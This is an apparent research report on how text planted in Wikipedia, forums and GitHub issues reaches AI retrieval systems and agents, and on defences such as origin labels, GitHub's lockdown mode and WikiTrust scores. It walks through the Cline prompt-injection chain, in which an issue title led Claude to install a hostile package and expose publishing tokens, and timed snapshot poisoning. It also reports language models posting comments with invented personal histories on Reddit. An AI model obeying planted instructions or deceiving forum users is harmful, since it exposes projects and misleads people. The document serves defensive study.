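The case of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, comes closest to confirmed harm from text that a stranger posted. In December 2025, the project began using Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. The software inserted each issue's title into Claude's prompt and allowed Claude to run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore send Claude instructions by opening an issue.

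Security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how an attacker could use this to take over the project's releases:

1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in the title.
2. Claude follows it and installs a package that the attacker controls.
3. The package plants files in a cache, a store of files that the project's automated jobs share.
4. The job that publishes new versions of Cline loads those files, which then steal its publishing tokens.

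Khan reported the fault on 1 January 2026, received no reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline then quickly removed the system and tried to replace its tokens, but left one working. On 17 February, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can control much of a user's computer. This version stayed up for about eight hours, and people and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

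Cline confirmed the unauthorised release. Khan believes someone found his test of the attack on GitHub and used the same method. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the release did far less damage than malware could have. Even so, thousands of downloads contained software that users hadn't requested.

The project passed every new issue straight to its agent, so this attacker didn't have to guess a user's question or wait for a search engine to return a page. The agent had to read the issues to label them, but it didn't need permission to run commands.

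## How long planted falsehoods survive on Wikipedia and forums

Liu and colleagues deleted their false articles themselves, so their tests couldn't show how long the platforms would have left them up. The best historical evidence on that comes from Wikipedia, whose volunteers have been removing invented text for more than 20 years. A falsehood that stays up for years has far more chances to reach an AI system, but one that lasts only minutes can still do so if a crawler copies the page in time. AI search may also keep citing a page after its deletion.

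### Hoax articles on English Wikipedia

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied articles about people, events and things that don't exist. They collected 21,218 articles that an editor of the English Wikipedia had flagged as a hoax and that editors then deleted after a discussion. Since November 2007, volunteers have "patrolled" new articles, which means checking whether they look genuine. They reach 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax lasted between patrol and flagging:

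| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

Editors found most hoaxes during patrol or very soon afterwards, but discovery then slowed sharply. A hoax that survived a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

The table counts hoaxes, but a retrieval system's risk depends on how long they stay online. Of 1,000 hoaxes that follow this pattern, the 900 that editors flag within an hour of patrol spend at most 900 hours online in total after patrol. The 10 that last more than a year spend at least 87,600 hours online, nearly 100 times as long. Although Wikipedia corrects most hoaxes quickly, a program that copies pages for an AI system at random moments will therefore seldom pick up a typical hoax, and most of the hoaxes it does pick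 up will be long-lived.

People visited many of the surviving hoaxes. The 1,175 that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. Over their lifetimes, 375 hoaxes had more than 1,000 views and 24 had more than 10,000. Editors tended to find hoaxes with more daily readers sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

### What the survivors looked like

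Kumar and colleagues called a hoax successful if it lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared the 301 successful hoaxes with equal numbers of three other kinds of article created on the same days:

| Kind of article | Median length in words | Average share of plain text | Median links to other articles | Created within an hour of the author registering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
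| Genuine, never flagged | 71 | 58% | 12 | 3% |
| Genuine, wrongly flagged as a hoax | 81 | 81% | 3 | 25% |
| Successful hoax | 134 | 71% | 11 | 25% |
| Failed hoax | 105 | 92% | 0 | 60% |

Failed hoaxes were mostly plain text, with almost no links, references, fact boxes or other wiki formatting, while successful ones looked much more like ordinary articles. Genuine articles with little formatting risked being mistaken for hoaxes, which suggests that editors relied heavily on appearance.

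Some hoaxers also seem to have mentioned their subjects in other Wikipedia articles shortly before creating the hoaxes. Among successful hoaxes whose subjects had already been mentioned elsewhere, 24% were created within an hour of the first mention, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. Users who weren't logged in added 45% of these first mentions, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers, who had logged out to hide the connection.

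Length may be a less dependable sign than the table implies. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) examined a smaller set of known hoaxes and found that most were about as long as the genuine articles they were compared with, or slightly shorter. It did confirm that hoaxes contain more plain text and fewer external links. On the Polish Wikipedia, an article about Henryk Batuta, an invented revolutionary, was only ten sentences long and lasted 15 months.

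### How well people recognise invented text

Kumar and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers can spot a hoax, using 64 successful hoaxes and 64 genuine articles of similar length and formatting. They showed paid online raters one of each, side by side, and asked which was the hoax. The raters could read the articles but not search the web or follow links. They chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect shorter articles and those with fewer links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in these pairs.

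A classifier, a program that learned from earlier examples, chose correctly 86% of the time on the same pairs. Unlike the raters, it had access to the author's editing history, mentions of the subject elsewhere on Wikipedia, and how closely the linked articles were connected to each other. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. AI systems that receive only a page's text may have the same problem, because they also lack the information that made the classifier useful.

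The classifier would also raise many false alarms in practice. In a separate test on equal numbers of hoaxes and genuine articles, it was right 92% of the time. If one article in 1,000 were a hoax and the classifier were wrong equally often about both kinds, only about 1% of the articles it flagged would be hoaxes. The classifier may still be useful for choosing articles to check by hand. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a more recent paper on detection, compares hoaxes with 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects.

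People may be no better at spotting text that a language model has written to deceive an AI system. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack that adjusts a passage until a RAG system retrieves it for a chosen question, while keeping the passage fluent. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false answer. Qian formatted 50 of these passages as Wikipedia paragraphs, along with 50 from each of two earlier attacks, and asked three volunteers with editing experience whether each would survive patrol. The volunteers expected 78% of the new passages to survive, compared with 34% and 12% for the earlier attacks.

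The earlier attacks often produced garbled text, so the comparison mainly shows that people notice gibberish. None of the 150 passages were genuine, so we don't know how many real paragraphs the volunteers would have passed. Qian also acknowledges that three volunteers may not represent Wikipedia's patrollers, and that they judged the passages without an account history, a surrounding article or later readers who might object. Real patrollers did much better with the hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied, flagging 12,901 and letting 2,692 (17%) through. But those hoaxes were whole articles, mostly written by people, and the count includes only those that somebody eventually found.

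### Hoaxes that nobody has found

A dataset of this kind includes only hoaxes that editors have discovered. It omits the most successful ones, which are either still online or were deleted for another reason by somebody who did not realise that the subject was invented.

Counting undetected hoaxes would change some figures much more than others. About 1% of the 21,218 known hoaxes, or some 212, lasted more than a year. If another 500 had been online that long without anyone noticing, the share lasting more than a year would rise to 3.3%, while the share flagged within an hour would fall only from 90% to 88%. So the finding that editors catch most hoaxes quickly is fairly secure, but the number of long-lived hoaxes could be several times higher than the record suggests.

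Kumar and colleagues ran their classifier on Wikipedia's full history and found hoaxes that had gone undetected. One was an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. It had been up for 6 years and 11 months when an editor confirmed it was a hoax and deleted it. Another, about an invented children's author, had lasted 19 months. These finds can't show how many hoaxes remain, because a classifier trained on discovered hoaxes is best at finding similar ones.

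The dataset also leaves out false sentences in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no way to label a single sentence as a hoax. The broadband attacker would probably add that kind of sentence. The best-known case is the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, which falsely described him as a suspected assassin. According to his own account, quoted in electricmonk.nl's *officialwire rectify the article* (2005), the text stayed up for four months. Three days after it appeared, a volunteer edited it but corrected only the spelling of "early".

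### Errors planted to test the editors

Researchers who plant errors themselves can avoid the selection problem, because they also know about the errors that nobody finds. In August 2004, the academic Alexander Halavais added 13 errors to Wikipedia, and editors spotted all of them within hours (Willison, *31st August 2004*, 2004). Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports that the errors included claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years and that a Disney film had won an Oscar for editing. The *Chronicle of Higher Education*, quoted by the blogger Jerz, credited editors who regularly check the list of recent changes.

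A similar test had the opposite result. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative*, Frozen North reported adding five errors over five days, all of which stayed until the tester removed them. Both tests were tiny, and they differed in method. An editor who catches one false edit can look up the same user's other changes, so when several errors are added together, finding one tends to lead to the removal of the rest.

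For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), Magnus added small false claims to articles about philosophers in late 2007 and watched them for 48 hours. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008), editors corrected between a third and a half of them, with a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes. Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists all 36 claims. Editors removed 15, marked three as needing a citation, and left the other 18 untouched for the full 48 hours.

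The precautions didn't fully work, because three editors each removed several of the claims in a row. If each editor's batch of removals counts as one discovery, the removal rate falls to about 30%. That is probably a better guide to how often a lone false sentence gets removed than Halavais's 100% removal rate.

Chance also affected how long a falsehood survived. Almost 52 hours after Magnus wrote that David Hume had taken up wrestling, an anonymous vandal replaced part of the article with obscenities. The editor who repaired the damage noticed the wrestling claim and asked for a citation two minutes later. Even absurd claims could go unnoticed. Editors removed a claim that Hegel ran naked through a foyer, but not one that Karl Popper thought milking a cow was the best preparation for philosophy.

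Fifteen years later, Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although both Wikipedia and its community had changed. Neither test tracked the surviving claims over months or years.

Errors with respectable sources can last much longer. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes a study of 1,181 citations to retracted papers. For citations that editors had added before the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years. Nobody planted these errors, but the delay suggests that editors seldom recheck a reference that looked sound at first.

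### Catching the moment when a page is copied

A falsehood that is quickly removed from a page can last indefinitely in a copy of that page. If a false edit stays up for 10 minutes and a program copies the page once a day at a random time, the chance that it copies the false version is 10 minutes out of 1,440, or about 0.7%. Similarly, if an agent opens the live page whenever a user asks a question, and questions arrive evenly through the day, about 0.7% of that day's users get the false version.

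An editor who knows when the copying will happen is far more likely to get an edit into the copy. If the program copies the page at noon, an edit made at 11:55 that lasts 10 minutes will be in the copy. If the prediction is less precise, the edit has to last longer to cover the whole period when the copying might happen.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examined how closely someone could predict the timing of Wikipedia's official snapshots. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from collecting the whole live site and instead publishes these snapshots, which developers use to train models. RAG systems can also draw on them, and Qian ran some tests on passages sampled from one. Wikipedia starts a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day to finish it. An edit that stays up for 10 minutes and isn't timed to a snapshot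 has only about a 0.05% chance of being in one.

The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes when it starts. If the program reached an article nine hours after starting last time, it will probably take about nine hours to reach it next time. Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copied each article, but Carlini and colleagues could estimate this from which edits a snapshot included and which it missed. Allowing for errors in both the estimate and the prediction, they expected to predict the time to within about an hour on average.

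They then measured how quickly editors undo one another's changes, using all edits from January 2021 to June 2022. Editors made about half the reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day, but 32% took more than an hour. These figures include only edits that somebody reversed, so they too leave out falsehoods that nobody noticed.

Carlini and colleagues combined the two measurements and estimated that a well-timed false edit would have reached the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles. They kept the estimate low by counting an edit as too late whenever it might have missed the snapshot, and by assuming only one attempt per article. But they ignored bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would make it hard to attack many articles at once. Those limits would matter less to someone targeting a single page, such as the one on broadband contracts, who could also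 keep restoring the text.

For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions often take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers made no edits because they considered it unethical.

They proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in a random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of articles from a single badly timed or random edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make during that day. Based on measured repair times, this would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from about 50% to 90%. A company that builds its own retrieval collection from Wikipedia could also wait a day, but its answers about recent events would be a day out of date. Waiting a day wouldn't remove the false claims that survived Magnus's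 48 hours.

### How copied hoaxes gain supporting sources

The longest-lived hoaxes show why time doesn't always work in the editors' favour. Other people may repeat a false claim while it is online, and their books and articles then appear to confirm it. The usual sequence is:

1. Someone adds a false claim to Wikipedia without a good source.
2. A journalist or author copies it without saying where it came from.
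3. A Wikipedia editor finds the published version and adds it as a reference.
4. Later readers see two sources that agree, although one copied the other.

The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011. It helped sustain a hoax about Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the electric toaster, for about ten years. In 2012, a friend of a real student of that name edited the toaster article as a joke to credit him with inventing the device in 1893. A full biography with a doctored photograph followed. Books and newspapers repeated the story, so anyone who tried to check it in print could have found apparent confirmation. The hoax was exposed in 2022 after a teenage reader noticed that the photograph looked edited.

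According to Kumar and colleagues, at least one non-fiction book presented Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up Aboriginal god, as a real deity before the Wikipedia hoax came to light in March 2015. Deleting the article didn't change the book, so an AI system that retrieves the book's text could repeat the claim even if it never reads Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues mention the defence of trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would normally have to plant the claim on all of them, but a plausible hoax can spread to other sites without further effort, which weakens the defence. The check works only if the sites reached the claim independently, and a retrieval system usually can't tell whether they did.

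Formal review doesn't reliably catch an invented subject either. Wikipedia labels an article a "good article" after another editor reviews it against a list of criteria. An article on the Bicholim conflict, an imaginary war in 17th-century India, held that status for about five years before an editor exposed the hoax in 2012. Reviewers may accept references to obscure books that they can't obtain.

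An editor known as Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles on invented medieval Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia between 2012 and 2022. She used machine translation to read Russian sources and made up whatever she couldn't follow. Other editors trusted her as a scholar and checked that she gave sources, but not that the sources supported her text. Some of the sources didn't exist. Because the articles linked to one another and described the same invented events and places, each made the others look more credible. Volunteers later had to review her edits to more than 300 articles.

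Yifan, a novelist who wanted to use one of her stories about a silver mine, exposed her. He noticed that the Russian articles on the same subjects were much shorter or missing, and asked Russian speakers to check the references. An AI system could easily compare articles across languages, but a missing article is weak evidence of a hoax, since many real subjects have an article in only one language. Editors of the English, Arabic and Russian editions had also translated one of her articles, so the comparison could have made that article seem reliable.

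### What is known about forums

These studies are hard to repeat on Reddit because it doesn't publish a full history of edits and deletions. The best evidence comes from an experiment on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,000 comments there without telling anyone. Some comments included false personal histories, such as working as a trauma counsellor. The subreddit's rules required users to disclose AI-generated text.

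The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, and the moderators told members the following month. By the researchers' count, users had awarded the accounts more than 100 "deltas", which the subreddit uses to mark comments that changed someone's mind. The subreddit had active volunteer moderators and members who had come to argue, so fluent false comments can evidently survive for months on a well-run forum.

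The experiment doesn't give a survival rate because the researchers wanted to measure persuasion. Reddit said afterwards that it had detected many of the accounts, so some comments may have disappeared early. The false statements were also mostly about the writers' own lives, which other users can't check. Users could more easily disprove a comment recommending a cancellation service that doesn't exist, but only if they looked it up.

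If someone corrects a false claim on a forum, they usually do so in a reply, which leaves the original comment in place, whereas a correction on Wikipedia replaces the false sentence. A system given the whole thread may receive both the claim and the correction, but one given only a snippet may receive the claim alone.

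## Telling user text from publisher text within one site

Moderators miss some planted text and remove other text too late, so a retrieval system has reason to treat text from the public more cautiously than text from the publisher. A system that could tell the two apart could keep a newspaper's article and discard the comments below it. It would also keep the useful pages that a developer loses by blocking whole domains, as Zhang and colleagues did with eight sites. The available methods range from rules about web addresses to data fields that identify who wrote each comment.

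### Subdomains and paths

The coarsest method relies on the page's address. The site's operator decides where users' text goes, so a developer can write a rule that allows, for example, a shop's help pages but not its community forum. Someone who posts in the forum normally can't move the post into the help pages, so the signal is hard to forge. It is strongest when a site keeps its users' files on a separate domain, as GitHub does.

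Many sites don't separate user text from publisher text by address. Newspapers usually show readers' comments at the same address as the article. Forbes has published staff reporters and outside contributors under the same /sites/ path. On GitHub, the path identifies the project, but all of its issues have the same kind of address, whoever opened them. Some newspapers separate comments by accident because they use an outside service such as Disqus, which loads comments from its own servers. A program that doesn't run the page's scripts never receives the comments.

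A path rule has no general accuracy rate. It works on a site as long as the site keeps the layout that the developer checked, and a redesign can break it without warning.

Some operators keep users' pages out of search. In October 2026, Google advised services that let users create shareable pages to do this by default when the pages aren't meant for search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*. This stops strangers from benefiting from the domain's reputation in search results, but a forum that wants visitors from search can't use it.

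### Google's policy on rented sections

Google Search already judges some parts of a site separately from the rest. According to its spam policies, though, it generally presumes that a page matches the quality of other pages on its domain. This presumption can hurt a site, and Google (2021) warned owners that poor material in one part could affect the ranking of the whole. It also gives outsiders a reason to pay for space on a well-known domain. In *Explaining site reputation abuse*, Rijo (2026) cites a practitioner's estimate of $600 to more than $2,000 for one placement.

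In March 2024, Google announced a policy against publishing third-party content on a site mainly because that site already ranks well. A day after enforcement began in May, coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking. Human reviewers apply the penalties, known as manual actions, to the offending section rather than the whole site.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024) made the rule stricter: no amount of involvement by the host excuses a violation. It counts a site's own users and freelancers as third parties. It also warns that moving a section to another folder or subdomain doesn't resolve the problem, so Google doesn't rely on the address alone. Apart from penalizing violations, Google's automated systems look for sections "independent or starkly different" from the main site and rank them as if they were separate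 sites.

Publishers objected that Google was penalising an ordinary source of income. On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Commission is assessing whether Google offers publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). It could fine Google's parent company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, as Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025) reports. By May 2026, Google had offered to change the policy, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026).

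Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under this policy have had no effect since 30 August 2026 on results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead classify the section as separate, so that over time it ranks independently of its host. The penalties continue elsewhere, so the same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. Google was still notifying site owners of the change in early November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026). News reports up to then mention no Commission decision closing the case.

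The current policy also reverses part of the 2024 wording. Reviewers now ask whether the host contributed enough work or editorial oversight for the section to count as part of the main site. They consider whether the section's design and quality match the main site's, who claims responsibility for the text, and whether near-identical text appears on other sites.

The European version is closer to what a retrieval system needs, because it can remove the reputation a section gets from the main site without penalising anyone. But the separated section keeps the main site's ranking signals for a while, so a paid article could still benefit from them. Google's documentation gives no error rate for either the human reviews or the automated separation.

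Neither version of the policy would do much about the broadband comment. The policy exempts forums and comment sections, and it depends on the host's reasons for publishing, but a commenter doesn't need the host's cooperation. Google has a separate rule against user-posted spam, and its spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search, but the comment may not look like spam.

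### Labels for links and posts

Finer methods use labels in the page's HTML. In 2019, Google introduced rel="ugc", a label that sites can attach to links in users' posts. The site's software adds the label, and a commenter usually can't remove it. WordPress adds it to links in comments automatically, so many blogs have it. GitHub instead marks links in issues with the older rel="nofollow", which websites also apply to links their own staff wrote.

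Search engines use these labels to decide how to treat a link, but the labels don't mark where a user's text begins and ends. The broadband comment could name the false service without linking to it, and would then have no label. A program might guess that a user wrote a paragraph containing a rel="ugc" link, but a paragraph without one could still have come from a user.

Sites can label user text with Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software. It has types for comments, forum posts and reviews, each with a field for the author. Sites usually put this information in a block of data that readers don't see. A commenter can't normally change the type, but the site copies the commenter's chosen name and text into the block. The "Review" type is also ambiguous, since it may describe a customer's opinion or a newspaper critic's. Some sites label only the main article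 and leave out the comments.

Google now gives large forums another reason to use these types. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Takes Applications For A UGC Pipeline Separate From Crawling*, Google documented a programme in October 2026 that lets approved platforms send it users' posts directly. Platforms must have valid schema.org markup or be prepared to add it, and every post must belong to a creator with a public profile. Google would therefore receive the author's identity with the text instead of finding it on the page.

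The programme could also help a false post spread, because Google wants new posts, ideally within minutes. Platforms have to moderate actively, but their moderators often need longer than that.

### Software that finds comment regions

A retrieval system can also try to find the comments without relying on the site's labels. Extraction programs look for clues such as the names of page elements, the number of links in a block of text, and its position. Most of these clues come from the site's template, which a commenter can't change. But commenters control the length and style of their comments, so a long, polished comment may look more like part of an article than a short one.

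Trafilatura, a popular extraction program, separates comments from the main text and returns both by default. Its structured output puts the comments in their own field, but its plain-text output places them after the article without a label, so the boundary is lost even when the program identified it correctly.

Benchmarks for extraction programs usually measure how much of the main text a program recovers and how much other text it lets through. A program can score well on both and still let an injection through. If it correctly extracts a 1,000-word article but adds a planted comment of 20 words, 98% of its output is correct. To measure protection against injection, a benchmark would have to count the pages on which any user's text got through.

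*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) takes a more cautious approach for agents that operate a computer. It counts part of a page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what that part displays. Under this definition, the word "created" before a post's date is the operator's text, but the date is user-generated because the user chose when to post.

The agent in this design has two models, and the one that decides what to do never receives the user-generated parts of a page. The software works from the accessibility tree, the description of a page that browsers build for screen readers. It masks anything on the screen that has no matching entry in the tree, because that content would otherwise reach the deciding model unchecked. The agent may lose useful text as a result.

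The browser's address bar stays visible because websites can't write in it, and the agent may click only on trusted addresses. But a Reddit thread's address contains words from its title, so a user who starts the agent on a thread could expose it to a few words that a stranger wrote.

### One GitHub issue, part by part

Suppose a public GitHub project makes software for comparing broadband contracts. An outsider opens an issue asking the project to recommend the false cancellation service. A bot confirms receipt in a comment that repeats the issue's title. A maintainer then quotes the outsider's recommendation and replies that the project will consider it.

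GitHub's API returns each issue and comment with its author's username, account type, and relationship to the project, such as owner, member or none. GitHub fills in these fields itself, so an outsider can't forge them by typing something else. However, an outsider can earn the slightly better label of "contributor" by getting one code change accepted.

| Part of the page | Who chose the words | Author label in the API | What may survive in plain text |
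|---|---|---|---|
| Interface text, such as "opened" | GitHub | None, as the API omits this text | The words, mixed with users' text |
| The issue | The outsider | The outsider, with no relationship to the project | The username |
| The bot's comment | The bot's developer and the outsider | A bot account | The username and the word "bot" |
| The maintainer's reply | The maintainer | The maintainer, as a member | The username and the word "Member" |
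| The quotation in that reply | The outsider | The maintainer, as a member | Sometimes a quotation mark or symbol |

In plain text, "Member" is an ordinary word, so the outsider could write lines that look like the start of a new comment by a maintainer. In the API's output, those lines would stay inside the outsider's own comment. A developer loses this protection by joining all the fields into one block of text before passing them to the model.

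The bot and the quotation are harder to label because the account that posted the text didn't write all of it. In the source of a GitHub comment, a ">" at the start of a line marks a quotation. The symbol usually survives conversion to Markdown, but a program that extracts the displayed text may drop it. It doesn't show whom the maintainer is quoting or whether the quotation is accurate.

Strictly dividing publisher text from user text would help little on this page. GitHub's staff wrote only the interface text, so *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* would classify both the maintainer's reply and the outsider's issue as user-generated. A programmer's agent needs to distinguish which of the users can change the project's code.

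GitHub (2025) added an option called lockdown mode to the MCP software that connects agents to its service. In public repositories, it supplies only text by users with push access, meaning permission to change the project's files directly. A request for an outsider's issue returns an error, while some of the software's other tools leave out outsiders' text and return the rest. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter also covers pull requests, comments and discussions. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) notes that the mode doesn't affect private repositories.

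Lockdown mode should stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated with a public issue. It would probably still let the maintainer's quotation through, because it checks who posted a comment, not who first wrote each sentence.

The filter also depends on checking permissions correctly. The security company Aikido reports that versions before 1.0.3 could misjudge who had push access and did not explicitly handle trusted bots. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes another fault that could apply one user's permissions to another user's request, letting outsiders' text through.

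Even a perfect filter wouldn't suit an agent like Cline's, whose job was to sort issues submitted by the public. A filter in GitHub's MCP software also wouldn't have covered that agent, because the project's own software passed it the issue titles.

### Giving the labels to a model

A system can tell the model who wrote site users' text instead of deleting it. *ROPE* (2026) uses a program to assign the labels by fixed rules, so a planted instruction can't get a model to change them. The rules distinguish the user's request, text from an authenticated source that the request names, and protected fields in the user's own records. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, an authenticated sender address distinguishes her message from an impostor's. A GitHub username from the API could do the same, but if Alice pastes in a stranger's text, checking the sender identifies only Alice.

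A label written as ordinary words may also be easy to imitate. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes changing the model's architecture so that it receives the text's origin as a separate signal. An attacker could not alter that signal by typing a false label. The model would still depend on the software that assigns the origin. If that software marked the whole GitHub page as external content, the model would have no reliable way to tell the maintainer's text from the outsider's.

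Rewording can make text harder to trace even when its original label was right. *AGATE* (2026) tracks where the material in an agent's actions came from, using 153 records of attacks and experiments with deployed agents. Its analysis of failures identifies two difficulties for checks that compare content: agents rewrite material before using it, and they often have good reason to reuse outside material. The maintainer in the GitHub example could cause the first problem by summarising the outsider's suggestion instead of quoting it.

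*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a standard way for websites to declare where their content came from, what it was based on, and how much human oversight it received. Such a declaration could identify the outsider as the source of the maintainer's quotation. But websites would have to adopt the standard and fill in the declarations honestly, and the maintainer would have to record the source each time.

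These proposals mainly address planted instructions, which a system can ignore once it has identified them as a stranger's text. Identifying a forum user as the author of the broadband comment still leaves open whether the model should repeat the recommendation. The model could attribute it to one anonymous user, so that the reader can judge it, or leave the service out until it finds another source.

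### Columns, advertisements and quotations

News sites publish a lot of text that their staff didn't write. Outside columnists are third parties because the site doesn't employ them, but an editor has often read their columns before publication. Google's current policy exempts columns and opinion pieces. Google also says it is unlikely to act against, for example, a news site's cooking section written by a freelancer if the site names the author and shows editorial oversight.

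A retrieval system would do well to use the same test, because an editor's check, unlike a staff contract alone, makes it harder for a stranger to publish. But it is difficult to find out whether an editor checked a piece. A byline names the author but usually doesn't state their arrangement with the site, and it may be false. In autumn 2026, Google added a warning about deceptive authorship to its documentation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026).

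Sponsored pages cause the opposite error. The publisher places them in its own template and at its own address, so by most signals they look like the publisher's content, even though an advertiser wrote them. One of Google's examples is an article on a business publication's site with links to a marketplace for CBD oils. The article names no author, the site's menus don't link to it, and its text is copied from the marketplace. A retrieval system could check for the last two automatically, but an advertiser could defeat both checks by paying for original text and a menu link. Google's policy also permits advertorials meant for the publication's own readers, so a one-sided page can comply with it.

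Staff articles that quote users are the hardest to divide. A reporter might collect tips from Reddit on leaving a broadband contract and include the planted one. The address, the schema.org type and the byline all correctly identify the article as the newspaper's, and only the quotation marks show that part of it came from elsewhere. A system can't delete every quotation without losing what officials and experts told the reporter. If the article links to the thread, the system could treat the tip as a forum comment, but the link wouldn't show whether the reporter had checked it.

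### Wikipedia

Volunteers write nearly all the text of Wikipedia articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, supplies little more than the interface. A retrieval system that removes everything users can change loses the article, its title and its fact box, and keeps the menus. But treating the article as the publisher's text means accepting any false sentences in it.

The finer signals don't help either. A path rule can separate articles from the pages where editors discuss them, but volunteers write both. Wikipedia's schema.org data uses the type "Article", as a newspaper's might, and names "Contributors to Wikimedia projects" as the author and the Wikimedia Foundation as the publisher. This metadata is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a sentence that has survived ten years of checking from one added a minute ago.

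## Trust based on authors, edit history and individual revisions

A retrieval system can use a wiki's revision history to find out how old a sentence is, who wrote it, and how many people have edited the article since without removing it. Researchers were turning these records into scores well before AI search existed.

### How WikiTrust scored authors

WikiTrust, a research system from the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave each Wikipedia author a reputation and used it to score individual words. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes how authors gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when later editors quickly undo them. Because editors don't rate each other directly, an editor who wants to damage a rival's score has to undo the rival's work, and risks losing reputation if others restore it.

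After each edit, the program checks how much text from up to ten earlier revisions is still there. The author of each earlier revision gains this many points:

13.08 × 0.6 × *s* × *n*^0.6 × ln(1 + *R*)

Here *n* is the number of words the author added, *s* is the share that survives, and *R* is the later editor's reputation. A similar rule for deletions and rearrangements can take points away. New accounts start with 0.1 points and the maximum is 22,026. A top editor who leaves a passage alone gives its author about 100 times as many points as a newcomer would, so an attacker gains little by having a crowd of new accounts approve each other's text.

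Users who aren't logged in always have a score of 0.1. Newcomers start with the same low score as known vandals, because a vandal could otherwise escape a bad score by registering again. Adler and de Alfaro acknowledge that many authors with low scores are simply new.

Adler and de Alfaro tested the reputation scores on the French Wikipedia, leaving out users who weren't logged in. Other editors soon undid 23.9% of the changes by low-reputation authors, compared with 5.7% of all changes. But low-reputation authors made only 32.2% of the changes that were soon undone, so a filter that blocked them would have let through about two thirds of such changes. Scoring authors by their number of edits worked almost as well, with 21.6% of the changes by low-scoring authors soon undone. Adler and de Alfaro argue that authors would make needless edits if they knew they were scored this way.

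Editors also undo good edits, for example when news becomes outdated, so seven volunteers rated the quality of 680 revisions of the Italian Wikipedia. They judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, compared with only 16% of those by other authors. These ratings are better evidence that the reputation scores reflect quality, though the group was small and its members often disagreed.

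### From authors to words

In *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content*, Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008) put author reputation on a scale from 0 to 9 and gave every word a trust value on the same scale. The basic version works as follows:

- A new word starts at 0.4 times its author's reputation. The program also counts the author as the word's first reviewer, which raises the starting value to 0.616 times the reputation.
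- If a later editor leaves the word in place and has a reputation above its trust, the trust rises by 20% of the gap.
- If that editor changed something in the same paragraph, the trust rises by another 20% of the remaining gap, because the editor has probably read the word.

Suppose a new account with reputation 0 adds a recommendation of the false cancellation service to a wiki article on broadband contracts. An editor with reputation 9 then corrects a price in another paragraph. Next, an editor with reputation 6 adds a link at the far end of the paragraph containing the recommendation. The last column shows what would happen if an author with reputation 9 wrote the recommendation instead.

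| Revision | Calculation | Trust in the newcomer's sentence | Trust in the top author's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds the sentence | 0.616 × author's reputation | 0 | 5.5 |
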